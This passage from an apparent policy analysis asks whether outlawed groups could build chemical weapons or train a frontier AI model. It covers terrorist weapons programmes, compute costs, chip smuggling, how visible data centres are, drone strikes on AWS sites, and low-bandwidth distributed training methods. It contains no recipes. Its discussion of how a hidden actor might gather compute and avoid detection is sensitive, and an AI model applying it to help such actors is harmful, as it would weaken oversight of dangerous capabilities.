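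There is no evidence that Islamic State had a nuclear programme. It may have acquired some low-grade uranium at Mosul's university in 2014, but it is not known to have done anything with it. It also had no biological programme of its own, though a few sympathisers abroad experimented with toxins. In February 2016 it opened an online channel to recruit scientists and engineers from around the world for its military industry. By then the group was losing territory, and there is little sign that the channel produced much.

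Air strikes disrupted Islamic State's chemical programme but did not stop it. An American strike killed al-Sabawi in January 2015, yet the group's sulfur mustard attacks began about six months later, under his successors. American forces captured al-Afari in February 2016. That year, according to reports that Dass cites, the group moved its Mosul laboratories into residential districts to escape the bombing. The attacks ended only when it lost the city in July 2017. Islamic State could evidently keep producing a simple agent after its best expert died, but it needed to hold the territory where it made the agent.

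### Does the evidence show that havens matter?

*Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021), a master's thesis at Johns Hopkins University, compares Aum and Islamic State and concludes that more safe haven, or an ability to change approaches to technology, makes a chemical weapons effort more likely. Lucey scores each group on safe haven, technical experts, funding, production facilities, the leaders' support, and the ability to change approach. The argument for haven is that it came first and made several of the other factors possible. Aum's legal status as a religion let it buy land and run businesses without much interference, and Islamic State's conquests brought it experts, money and buildings.

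The order of events is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish the conclusion. Both groups count as having a haven and both made chemical weapons, so there is no group without a haven to compare them with. Lucey acknowledges that the study includes no groups that tried and failed, or that could have tried but did not, and suggests Lashkar-e-Tayyiba as an example for future work. That group had money, educated members and one of the most comfortable havens in the world, but no known chemical weapons effort.

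The six scores also don't show the most interesting difference between the two groups, which is that the one with territory made the easier weapon. Aum ruled no territory but could shop freely in a rich country, and it made sarin. Islamic State ruled millions of people and made sulfur mustard, which is considerably easier to produce. Lucey considers this a sensible adaptation and counts switching to something simpler as a form of success, which may be right from a military point of view. But a group that succeeds by choosing an easier technology is still working within the limit. Lucey himself suggests that the ability to change approach might matter more than a haven, because simple agents hardly need one.

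A better comparison is between Islamic State before and after it held secure territory. It first used stolen chlorine, and after gaining territory it made a real warfare agent, though a poor one. It gained money, staff and factories along with the territory, so nobody can separate their effects, but a group usually gets them together. Islamic State advanced about one step, to a weapon that chemists had mastered a century earlier.

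The study of adaptation by Vasseur and colleagues seems to offer further support, since it advises denying armed groups equipment and terrain. Its data show that groups commonly adopt new equipment and expand their territory. Of the 106 periods of about five years that the researchers examined, groups adopted new military equipment or technology in 60 and expanded their territory by force in 49. All 15 groups adopted new equipment or technology at some point, and 13 expanded by force.

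These figures only count how often groups changed, though, and the study did not test whether equipment or terrain caused other changes. It lists "creation of additional safe-haven" as one of the 46 adaptations, so it treats haven as something groups do rather than as a condition that helps them do other things. It also did not assess whether a change helped the group that made it. Boko Haram in Nigeria averaged 31 adaptations per period and FARC about 9.5, yet it was FARC that spent two decades learning to build submersibles. Sticking with one project probably matters more for difficult engineering than changing often. The recommendation to deny groups terrain may well be sound, but the support for it comes mostly from the wider literature and from cases like Mosul.

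### Too short and too contested

A defender of the haven theory can reply that neither al-Qaeda nor Islamic State had a fair chance. Al-Qaeda's work on anthrax and poisons in Afghanistan lasted less than three years. Islamic State held Mosul for three years, but American aircraft began bombing the group within two months of the city's capture. By Arsenault and Bacon's definition, much of its territory was a war zone, not a haven. Even Iran, with the Khan network's help, needed nearly two decades to start enriching uranium. A group with the same talent and a better haven would still have been putting up buildings when al-Qaeda and Islamic State lost theirs.

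This reply is largely right about the two cases. They cover only two or three years with a friendly host or a conquered city, so they cannot rule out that a group would achieve more in fifteen quiet years. Other groups have had longer. FARC operated in remote parts of Colombia for half a century, and from 1998 to 2002 the government left it in control of an area about the size of Switzerland. Its most advanced product was still a cargo submersible. Lashkar-e-Tayyiba used its decades of protection to train fighters and run charities. Neither group seems to have tried anything much harder, so they are weak evidence about what a determined group could achieve.

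The havens were short-lived partly because of what the groups did. Al-Qaeda lost Afghanistan because it used the country as a base to kill nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Islamic State drew in a large international coalition by seizing cities and massacring people there. The groups that most want catastrophic weapons are also likely to provoke military action against themselves. Host governments have reasons to restrain the groups they shelter, too. Lashkar-e-Tayyiba kept its haven partly because it did not attack the Pakistani state, and even so, India bombed its headquarters in May 2025. A government that shelters a group for its own purposes would probably be alarmed to find that group building something that could provoke an invasion.

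Afghanistan is again something of a test of whether a haven removes the limit. The Taliban returned to power in August 2021 and have now governed for about as long as they did while bin Laden lived there. Harmouch argues that conditions for al-Qaeda are returning to what they were before 2001, and cites a 2024 United Nations report of up to eight new training camps. Her evidence from the country is of camps, weapons stores, safe houses and returning commanders, while the case for renewed weapons research rests mainly on what al-Qaeda's leaders have written. Dass expects the group to be wary of restarting such work for fear of Western retaliation. Neither can be certain, because American officials admit that they see much less of Afghanistan than they did when they had troops there, and a laboratory as small as the one in Kandahar would be easy to miss. An enrichment plant would be harder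 to hide, and Afghanistan still has hardly any of the industry it would need.

Hezbollah and the Houthis are the best evidence against the objection that havens have been too short-lived. Hezbollah has existed since 1982 and dominated southern Lebanon for more than two decades after Israel withdrew in 2000. The Houthis have held Yemen's capital since 2014, with ministries, ports and a tax system. Both have workshops that assemble rockets and drones, but their best weapons, such as anti-ship missiles, still rely on Iranian designs and parts. In July 2025, after the Houthis had governed for more than ten years, Yemeni forces opposed to them intercepted about 750 tons of Iranian arms meant for them, including missiles, guidance parts and drone engines. Hezbollah's supply became much less secure in December 2024, when its ally Bashar al-Assad fell in Syria and it lost the land route from Iran.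 This test is also imperfect, because a group that can get missiles from a sponsor has little reason to spend ten years learning to make them. Still, the Houthis have had strong reason to stop relying on a supply line that their enemies keep trying to cut, and they still depend on it for the parts that are hardest to make.

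## What does it take to train a frontier AI model?

The leading AI companies depend on outside suppliers, as the Houthis do. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, but they do the training themselves, which is the step that matters here. An outlawed actor would also have to get enough computing power and do the training. In late 2026 that takes chips, electricity, buildings, skilled staff, data and a lot of money.

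### Sites and budgets

Developers train frontier models in data centres, buildings packed with computers and the equipment that cools them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much electricity the computing hardware at the largest ones can draw. In November 2026, the biggest was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis could draw about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028 if construction goes to plan. The data-centre figures are outside estimates, and about four in five should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

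Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion and its computing power at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. This one site costs about as much as the lower estimates for the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. It will not be the largest site for long, because by Epoch AI's count the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The companies use many sites at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide error ranges. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though about half of its computing in 2025 went to serving customers. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google,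 Meta and Microsoft together made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that their forecasts implied $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026.

### Data and people

Training data takes up little storage space. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth trained on more than 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. That is about 200 million books' worth of text, but as plain text it would fit on a few large hard drives. Much of the raw text is public. Developers also license material, pay experts to write examples and generate data with their existing models. Outsiders would find this additional data harder to match.

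Finding skilled staff is probably a bigger obstacle than getting data. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 180,000 chips would stop about every 17 minutes. Engineers have become better at catching faults and restarting quickly, but they learned much of this by running large clusters, which few people outside the leading companies have had the chance to do.

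Still, AI engineers, like submersible builders, get much better feedback than Aum's biologists did when growing anthrax. They can measure a model's error continuously during training and see within hours if something has gone wrong. They can also practise on small runs that cost a few thousand dollars.

### The chip count for one large run

Grok 4, which SpaceXAI (then called xAI) released in July 2025, still has the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip running at 35 percent of its peak speed does 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, so one chip would need 1.4 × 10^12 seconds, or about 45,000 years, to complete the run. A developer could finish it in a year with 45,000 chips, or in three months with about 180,000.

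The result depends heavily on utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training and rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They chose the utilisation range for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, so it may be somewhat low for the H100.

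| Utilisation | Chip-years | Chips needed for three months | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 45,000 | 180,000 | $0.6–1.2 billion |
| 25% | 63,000 | 250,000 | $0.8–1.7 billion |
| 15% | 106,000 | 420,000 | $1.4–2.8 billion |

The top row fits what is known about xAI's hardware. Its Colossus 1 site in Memphis had about 200,000 H100-equivalents from February 2025, five months before Grok 4 came out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5, an earlier and smaller model, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, keep the chips less busy, so a run with a lot of this kind of training would need more chips.

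A cluster of 180,000 chips would need roughly 200 megawatts if it used as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's whole fleet, or roughly 280 megawatts if it used as much as New Carlisle. At New Carlisle's cost per unit of computing power, the site would cost about $9 billion to build.

There seems to be no public compute estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often do not disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued, the largest run by September 2026 would have used more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 1.2 million H100-equivalents running for three months. The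 largest single site had about 760,000 at the end of May, so developers have let runs grow more slowly, made them longer or spread them over several sites.

### What a group would have to spend

In theory, a few outlawed groups could have paid to rent the computing power for the training run in the table's top row. The Islamic State in its best year and the Sinaloa cartel both probably had more revenue than that, but neither could easily have paid $9 billion for a site.

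The final run is also a small part of total spending on computing. Before it, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of released models. At that ratio, a developer whose final runs cost $1 billion would spend about $10 billion on computing for research and development. A follower that already knows which ideas work should need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

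A group that saved for several years would also need a larger run to reach the frontier than when it started. A Grok 4-sized run was at the frontier in 2025 and probably is not now. Computing gets cheaper in the meantime, but not by a factor of five each year.

### Chips come from very few companies

Nobody could secretly build a substitute for the supply chain behind AI chips such as the H100. Nvidia designs the H100 and TSMC manufactures it. For its most advanced chips, TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

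Huawei's difficulties show how hard it is to make advanced AI chips, even for a company that doesn't have to hide. Huawei has the Chinese government's backing, a vast home market and many thousands of engineers, but export controls keep it from getting the best chipmaking machines and much of the memory it needs. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing output, because chips made with its older manufacturing processes do less computing with each gigabyte. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an analysis that argues for keeping the export controls, says that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

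But an outlawed actor could buy chips instead of manufacturing them. Chips work when they arrive, and a buyer can replace a broken one without a visit from the maker's engineers. Some reach buyers whom governments want to exclude. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. At perhaps $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, including servers, $3 billion would buy 75,000 to 100,000 H100-class chips, around half of what the example needs. Those buyers presumably had somewhere safe to install the chips, since the Chinese government was not trying to shut them down.

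A group could also rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anyone with a payment card can rent a few by the hour, so small amounts of computing are about as easy to get as a commercial drone, but very large amounts are harder to get. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chips are not scarce, since 180,000 of them would be less than 1 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. But a customer asking for that many would be one of the biggest on the market, and the cloud company would want to know who was paying and why.

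### Outsiders can see the sites

Epoch AI's database shows how much a small institute can learn without police powers. Its researchers find candidate sites through announcements, news reports and satellite images, then study the images alongside permits and company disclosures. They can work out a site's power from the cooling equipment outside the buildings, and sometimes use drone or thermal images. Coverage is thinner below about 100 megawatts, but the example needs at least twice that.

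Lawful companies make their sites easy to find by announcing their plans and applying for permits. An outlawed actor would do neither, but it would still need the electricity. Taking 250 megawatts from the grid involves the utility, and in the United States requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Some companies have avoided the queue by generating their own power. A site of that size running on diesel would burn about 1.6 million litres a day, or about fifty tanker lorries. A government searching for the site would have more sources than Epoch AI has, including fuel sales, customs records and informants.

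Speed somewhat improves a secret builder's chance of finishing before being discovered. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At the illustrative 30 percent yearly risk of discovery used earlier for secret plants, about half of such projects would finish. A training run lasts only months, and at the same risk about nine in ten three-month runs would finish. But the companies that build this fast are rich and have permits and experienced contractors, so an outlaw group would probably take longer.

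An AI project also loses less in a raid than a weapons plant does. Developers save copies of the unfinished weights at intervals so they can resume after a fault. If soldiers seized the building two months into a run, a group with a copy elsewhere would have to replace its 180,000 chips, but it would keep the two months of training.

### Drones over the Gulf

Until 2026, the danger of an armed attack on a large data centre was mostly theoretical. In early March, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. On 3 March it expected full recovery to take "at least a day", as quoted in The National's *Drone strikes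 damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

Six months later, AWS had still not fully recovered. A second group of its data centres in Bahrain had failed in April, taking the whole Bahrain region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data and resources held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. The company was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times).

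AWS spreads each region over several availability zones so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. The company said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). The same article reports that the UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. Armed groups and Iran have adopted the same defences for weapons, but cooling hundreds of megawatts of computers inside a mountain would be difficult.

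The damaged sites served ordinary cloud customers, including banks, so these attacks are weak evidence of how a training run would fare. But a frontier site has the same weak points, since it needs continuous power and cooling, and its chips cost far more than the drones. A handful of drones caused this damage in two countries that host American military bases. An outlawed group would have no such protection, and governments could just send in the police.

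Amazon stayed in business. It had advised customers to move after the first strikes, and most had moved before the Bahrain region failed. Amazon had other regions to offer them and enough income to absorb the loss. A group with all its chips in one building would have to stop work, at least for some time.

### What legal protection buys

Credit is probably the most valuable thing a lawful company has. Hardly anyone pays for a $35 billion data centre out of savings. AI developers rent, and their landlords borrow against contracts that promise years of payments. Epoch AI reports that American utilities have hesitated to sign very large power contracts because a young company such as OpenAI might go bankrupt. This is likely one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build data centres for them. If lenders and utilities worry about a company with billions in revenue, they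 will not deal at all with an organisation that no court can hold to account.

Contracts also protect the customer. A company whose supplier delivers faulty servers can demand replacements or sue. An outlaw has to pay in advance and accept what arrives. Osama bin Laden was allegedly swindled over uranium this way. Lawful owners can also insure a site against fire and equipment failure, and lenders usually require it, though ordinary property policies tend to exclude war.

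A lawful laboratory can hire openly, which makes it easier to find staff. It can advertise, check references and let its researchers talk to colleagues elsewhere. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. A cartel could perhaps match that for one person, but the researcher would be giving up a legal career, and Aum's experience suggests that secrecy would shrink the pool of recruits further. Lawful companies also rely on the police to protect buildings that hold billions of dollars' worth of easily resold equipment, though this protection is so ordinary that they barely notice it.

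### Laboratories that spend much less

Several companies have come close to the frontier on smaller budgets than OpenAI's. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development in the year to mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in a year that ended a few months later. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 12 percent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, or roughly $30 million each. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, at about the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

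The two sets of numbers do not match exactly. GLM-5.3 came more than a year after the period covered by Z.ai's filing, and the company has probably spent more since it raised money from the public. The filing also omits some costs of hardware Z.ai owns, and the lag of six or seven months applies only to cyber skills. Another Chinese company, Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (weights) on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from Tech Buzz China, examines whether this is technically plausible.

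Companies that follow the leaders for less money also depend on them. They read published research, hire people who have worked elsewhere and sometimes train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share of their computing to final training runs, because they can skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it is right.

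Even if Z.ai now spends several times what its filing shows, its budget is within the range of what the richest outlawed groups have taken in. A lack of money therefore explains why no such group has trained a near-frontier model much less well than it explains why none has built a chip factory. However, MiniMax did all of its research computing on rented cloud services, and Z.ai seems to have done most of its own that way. Both could rent because they were registered companies with a bank account and a public address, and cloud providers were willing to serve them.

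## Can a model be trained across many small sites?

Cloud providers would probably refuse an outlawed group that asked for 180,000 chips in one place, but it might get smaller numbers in many places. To use them together, it would need distributed training, which means training one model on computers at many sites joined by slow connections. Each participating site or machine is called a node. Several start-ups and Google have trained models this way. The largest model known to have been trained over ordinary internet links has 72 billion parameters and took about a thousandth of the computing used for Grok 4.

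The main technical obstacle is the connection between the nodes. Engineers have cut the data that nodes exchange by a factor of thousands, but doing so requires extra computing or makes the model somewhat worse.

### Why training needs constant communication

Companies train a large model on thousands of chips at once, usually through data parallelism, in which each group of chips has a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on that data. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy. Without the averaging, the copies would diverge, and each would learn from only a fraction of the data.

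At every training step the groups exchange a gradient, which has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes how the start-up Pluralis Research trains models over the internet. It gives the speed of links between machines in a data centre as about 100 gigabits per second. Some connections in Pluralis's public run carried only about 80 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of that.

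Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, if every node had a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At each training step, a node sends its gradient and receives the average. At 32 bits per parameter, that is 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits, which takes about 8 days to transfer. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years. DeepSeek's own run, in a data centre, took about two months.

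Distance also adds delay, since light in optical fibre travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and each connection along the route adds a fixed amount more. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI calls it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. A later Epoch AI review is more optimistic, mainly because of methods that let nodes exchange much less data.

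### Averaging less often

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. All nodes begin a round with the same weights, θ. Node *m* trains its own copy for *H* ordinary steps on its own data, ends with weights θₘ, and sends the difference, θ − θₘ. The nodes average these differences and use the result to update θ for the next round. The update includes momentum, so changes in the same direction build up across rounds.

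The 2023 paper found that *H* could be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication by a factor of 500. In the DeepSeek example, that would shorten 5,000 years to about ten.

The loss arises because the copies move apart between averages. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updates from different nodes are almost at right angles to one another. The average of *M* updates is then about 1/√*M* as long as each one, so with sixteen nodes the shared model moves about a quarter as far as each node did alone. Averaging the length and direction of the updates separately gave better results, especially with sixteen nodes.

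### Sending less, and sending it in the background

Nodes can also compress what they send, for example by rounding each number to fewer bits. Douillard, Rush and colleagues rounded the updates of a small model from 16 bits to 4, and its error rose by 0.09 percent. With 2 bits the error rose by 32 percent, and with 1 bit by 83 percent.

Another way is to send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues did this in *Covenant-72B* (2026) with SparseLoCo. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes the method. Each node sends the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Sending one value in 64, at 14 bits instead of 32, makes the update about 146 times smaller (64 × 32/14).

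Dropping so much of each update would normally ruin the training. Error feedback prevents this by having each node store what it did not send and add it, slightly reduced, to its next update. Small changes that keep recurring therefore add up until they are large enough to send. This is probably why 2-bit values worked here but failed in Google's test.

Lidin and colleagues averaged every 30 steps, so their nodes sent about 4,400 times less data (146 × 30) than in ordinary training. By the same arithmetic, the DeepSeek example would need a little over a year of communication. That estimate is optimistic, because each node in this design downloads a separate update from every other node, and nobody has tried it on a model of that size.

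Nodes can also communicate while they compute. A later version of DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them in turn while training continues. In Google's 2026 experiments, a node sent one of 24 fragments at each step and received the averaged version two steps later. The delay makes the average slightly out of date but does little harm. Epoch AI estimates that local steps, 4-bit rounding and this overlap together cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. Researchers are still improving the overlap. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, replaces part of the exact averaging with approximate averaging that runs in the background, but it tests this only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

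### Splitting the model between nodes

DiLoCo requires every node to hold the whole model. Training usually keeps about three numbers for each parameter, the weight and two running averages, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 12 terabytes of chip memory at 32 bits per number. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the successors to the H100, has about 1.5 terabytes, so each node would need about eight of these servers.

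Pluralis instead gives each node some of the model's layers. Text passes through the layers in order, so each node sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the node that holds the next layers. Corrections then travel back the same way. In Snewin's example, a model has 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, and one passage of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 megabytes of activations at each layer. Sending one layer's activations takes about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second. If every layer were on a different node, one forward pass would take nearly three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

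Pluralis designs its models so that the activations always fit into a much smaller set of numbers, which cuts the 5 seconds to about 0.05. It reports that an 8-billion-parameter model built this way performs about as well as an ordinary one. Splitting also works better for larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between layers but quadruples the computing, so nodes spend a smaller share of their time on communication.

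The disadvantage is that training needs a working node for every group of layers. Pluralis assigns several nodes to each group so that training can continue if one fails, but its public run of the 7.5-billion-parameter model, on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips, still had problems. Nodes left without warning, and in some rounds a node could average its results with only 10 percent of its peers. The fastest chips were about five times as fast as the slowest, so the software had to send the faster ones more work. A node that joined late had to download 2.4 gigabytes for each layer before it could contribute.

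### Generating answers remotely

The later stages of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes much of the computing but needs little communication. A node has to download the model's weights, which takes a bit over two hours at 60 megabits per second for a model with 32 billion 16-bit parameters, but the answers it sends back are small text files. In the asynchronous version, nodes keep writing with weights that are two to five updates old instead of waiting for the latest ones.

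The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 across many small sites in 2025, using more than 800 nodes. Writing the answers the model learned from took about four times as much computing as updating its weights. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, so INTELLECT-2 is evidence about improving an existing model rather than creating one.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite benchmark tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from. They do not know whether remote generation caused this, since other reinforcement-learning projects have had similar trouble. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

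### What the runs have achieved

The table lists the main runs. Where no figure has been published, I estimate the amount of computation using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Computing | Participants | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s | About level with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that used similar computing |
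| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants only | Below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran |
| Pluralis (2025) | 8 billion, and 7.5 billion in the public run | At least 6 × 10^22 FLOP for the 8-billion model | More than 1,700 consumer chips in the public run | Similar to an ordinary model at 8 billion, according to Pluralis |
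| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | More than 800 nodes | Apparently below its starting model |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | About 5 × 10^23 FLOP | At most 20 nodes at once, at least 70 in all | Close to Meta's LLaMA-2-70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (Google, 2026) | 12 billion | Not published | 8 groups of chips in four US regions | A test of speed; smaller models matched ordinary training |

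Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Each node had at least eight B200 chips, and anyone with such a server could join and earn rewards through a cryptocurrency network. On average, about 24 nodes submitted updates and the run used about 17, because a program checked the updates and rejected poor ones. An actor that owned all the nodes would not need this filter.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on tests of common sense, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled because the data and training methods differ. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and was well behind the best closed models even then. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B answered 63.9 percent of a set of school maths problems correctly, while K2-Chat, a slightly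 smaller model trained in an ordinary data centre, answered 79 percent.

In each round, the nodes computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds on average, so they were computing about 94.5 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1. But the 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give. One compressed update is about 16 gigabits, which would take more than two minutes to upload at the stated 110 megabits per second. The numbers roughly fit if the speeds are really in megabytes per second. The connections would then be eight times faster than stated, and much faster than those in most homes.

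Google's test used even better connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional training could run over the same links. The longer technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning conventional training across regions would arrange more bandwidth in advance. Google also simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres. Keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time took 198 gigabits per second with conventional training and 0.84 with the new method. The lower figure is still fourteen times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

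No run has combined a large model with a large number of nodes. Covenant-72B had 20 nodes at a time. The runs with hundreds of participants either involved a 7.5-billion-parameter model or only generated answers for an existing one. Covenant-72B is evidence against Erdil's pessimism about the internet, but its nodes were servers that cost several hundred thousand dollars each, not the ordinary computers he had in mind.

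### How much extra computing it takes

Training with DiLoCo on 8 nodes instead of 1 lowers model quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI takes this figure from experiments that Google researchers published in 2025. It extrapolates to 10,000 nodes by assuming that every eightfold increase in nodes has the effect of another 1.5-fold cut in compute. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the total cut is a factor of 1.5^4.4, or about 6.

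| Nodes | Computing needed, relative to one site | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | Measured |
| 100 | 2.5 times | Extrapolated |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | Extrapolated |
| 10,000 | 6 times | Extrapolated |

Epoch AI calls its own extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested DiLoCo with close to 10,000 copies of a model. If the extrapolation held, a Grok 4-sized training run that needs 180,000 H100s for three months at one site would need more than a million H100s across 10,000 nodes.

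Google's newer results suggest that the measured penalty can shrink. With eight nodes, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. A 2-billion-parameter model was slightly behind after a short training run but slightly ahead after one fifty times longer. With sixteen nodes, the short run gave the same average on text tests but a lower one on image tests, 33.6 instead of 37.6. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce that gap. However, benchmark scores measure the penalty only roughly, because using 1.5 times the computing often raises a score by only a point or two. Two models can therefore score about the same even if one wasted a good deal of its computing.

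Other methods waste computing too. A node that loses its connection may have to discard work, and heavier compression can slow learning. The developers have tested the main techniques separately or in small combinations, and Epoch AI expects some to fail at larger scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates from a simulation that the hardware for distributed training would cost about $31 million at 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion at 10^26, as efficiency falls.

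The leading companies seem to find the losses significant. They train some models across several data centres, and Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. But they still build enormous single sites, even though it is hard to get enough electricity to them. They also pay for fast links between sites. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

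### Which of the old limits this loosens

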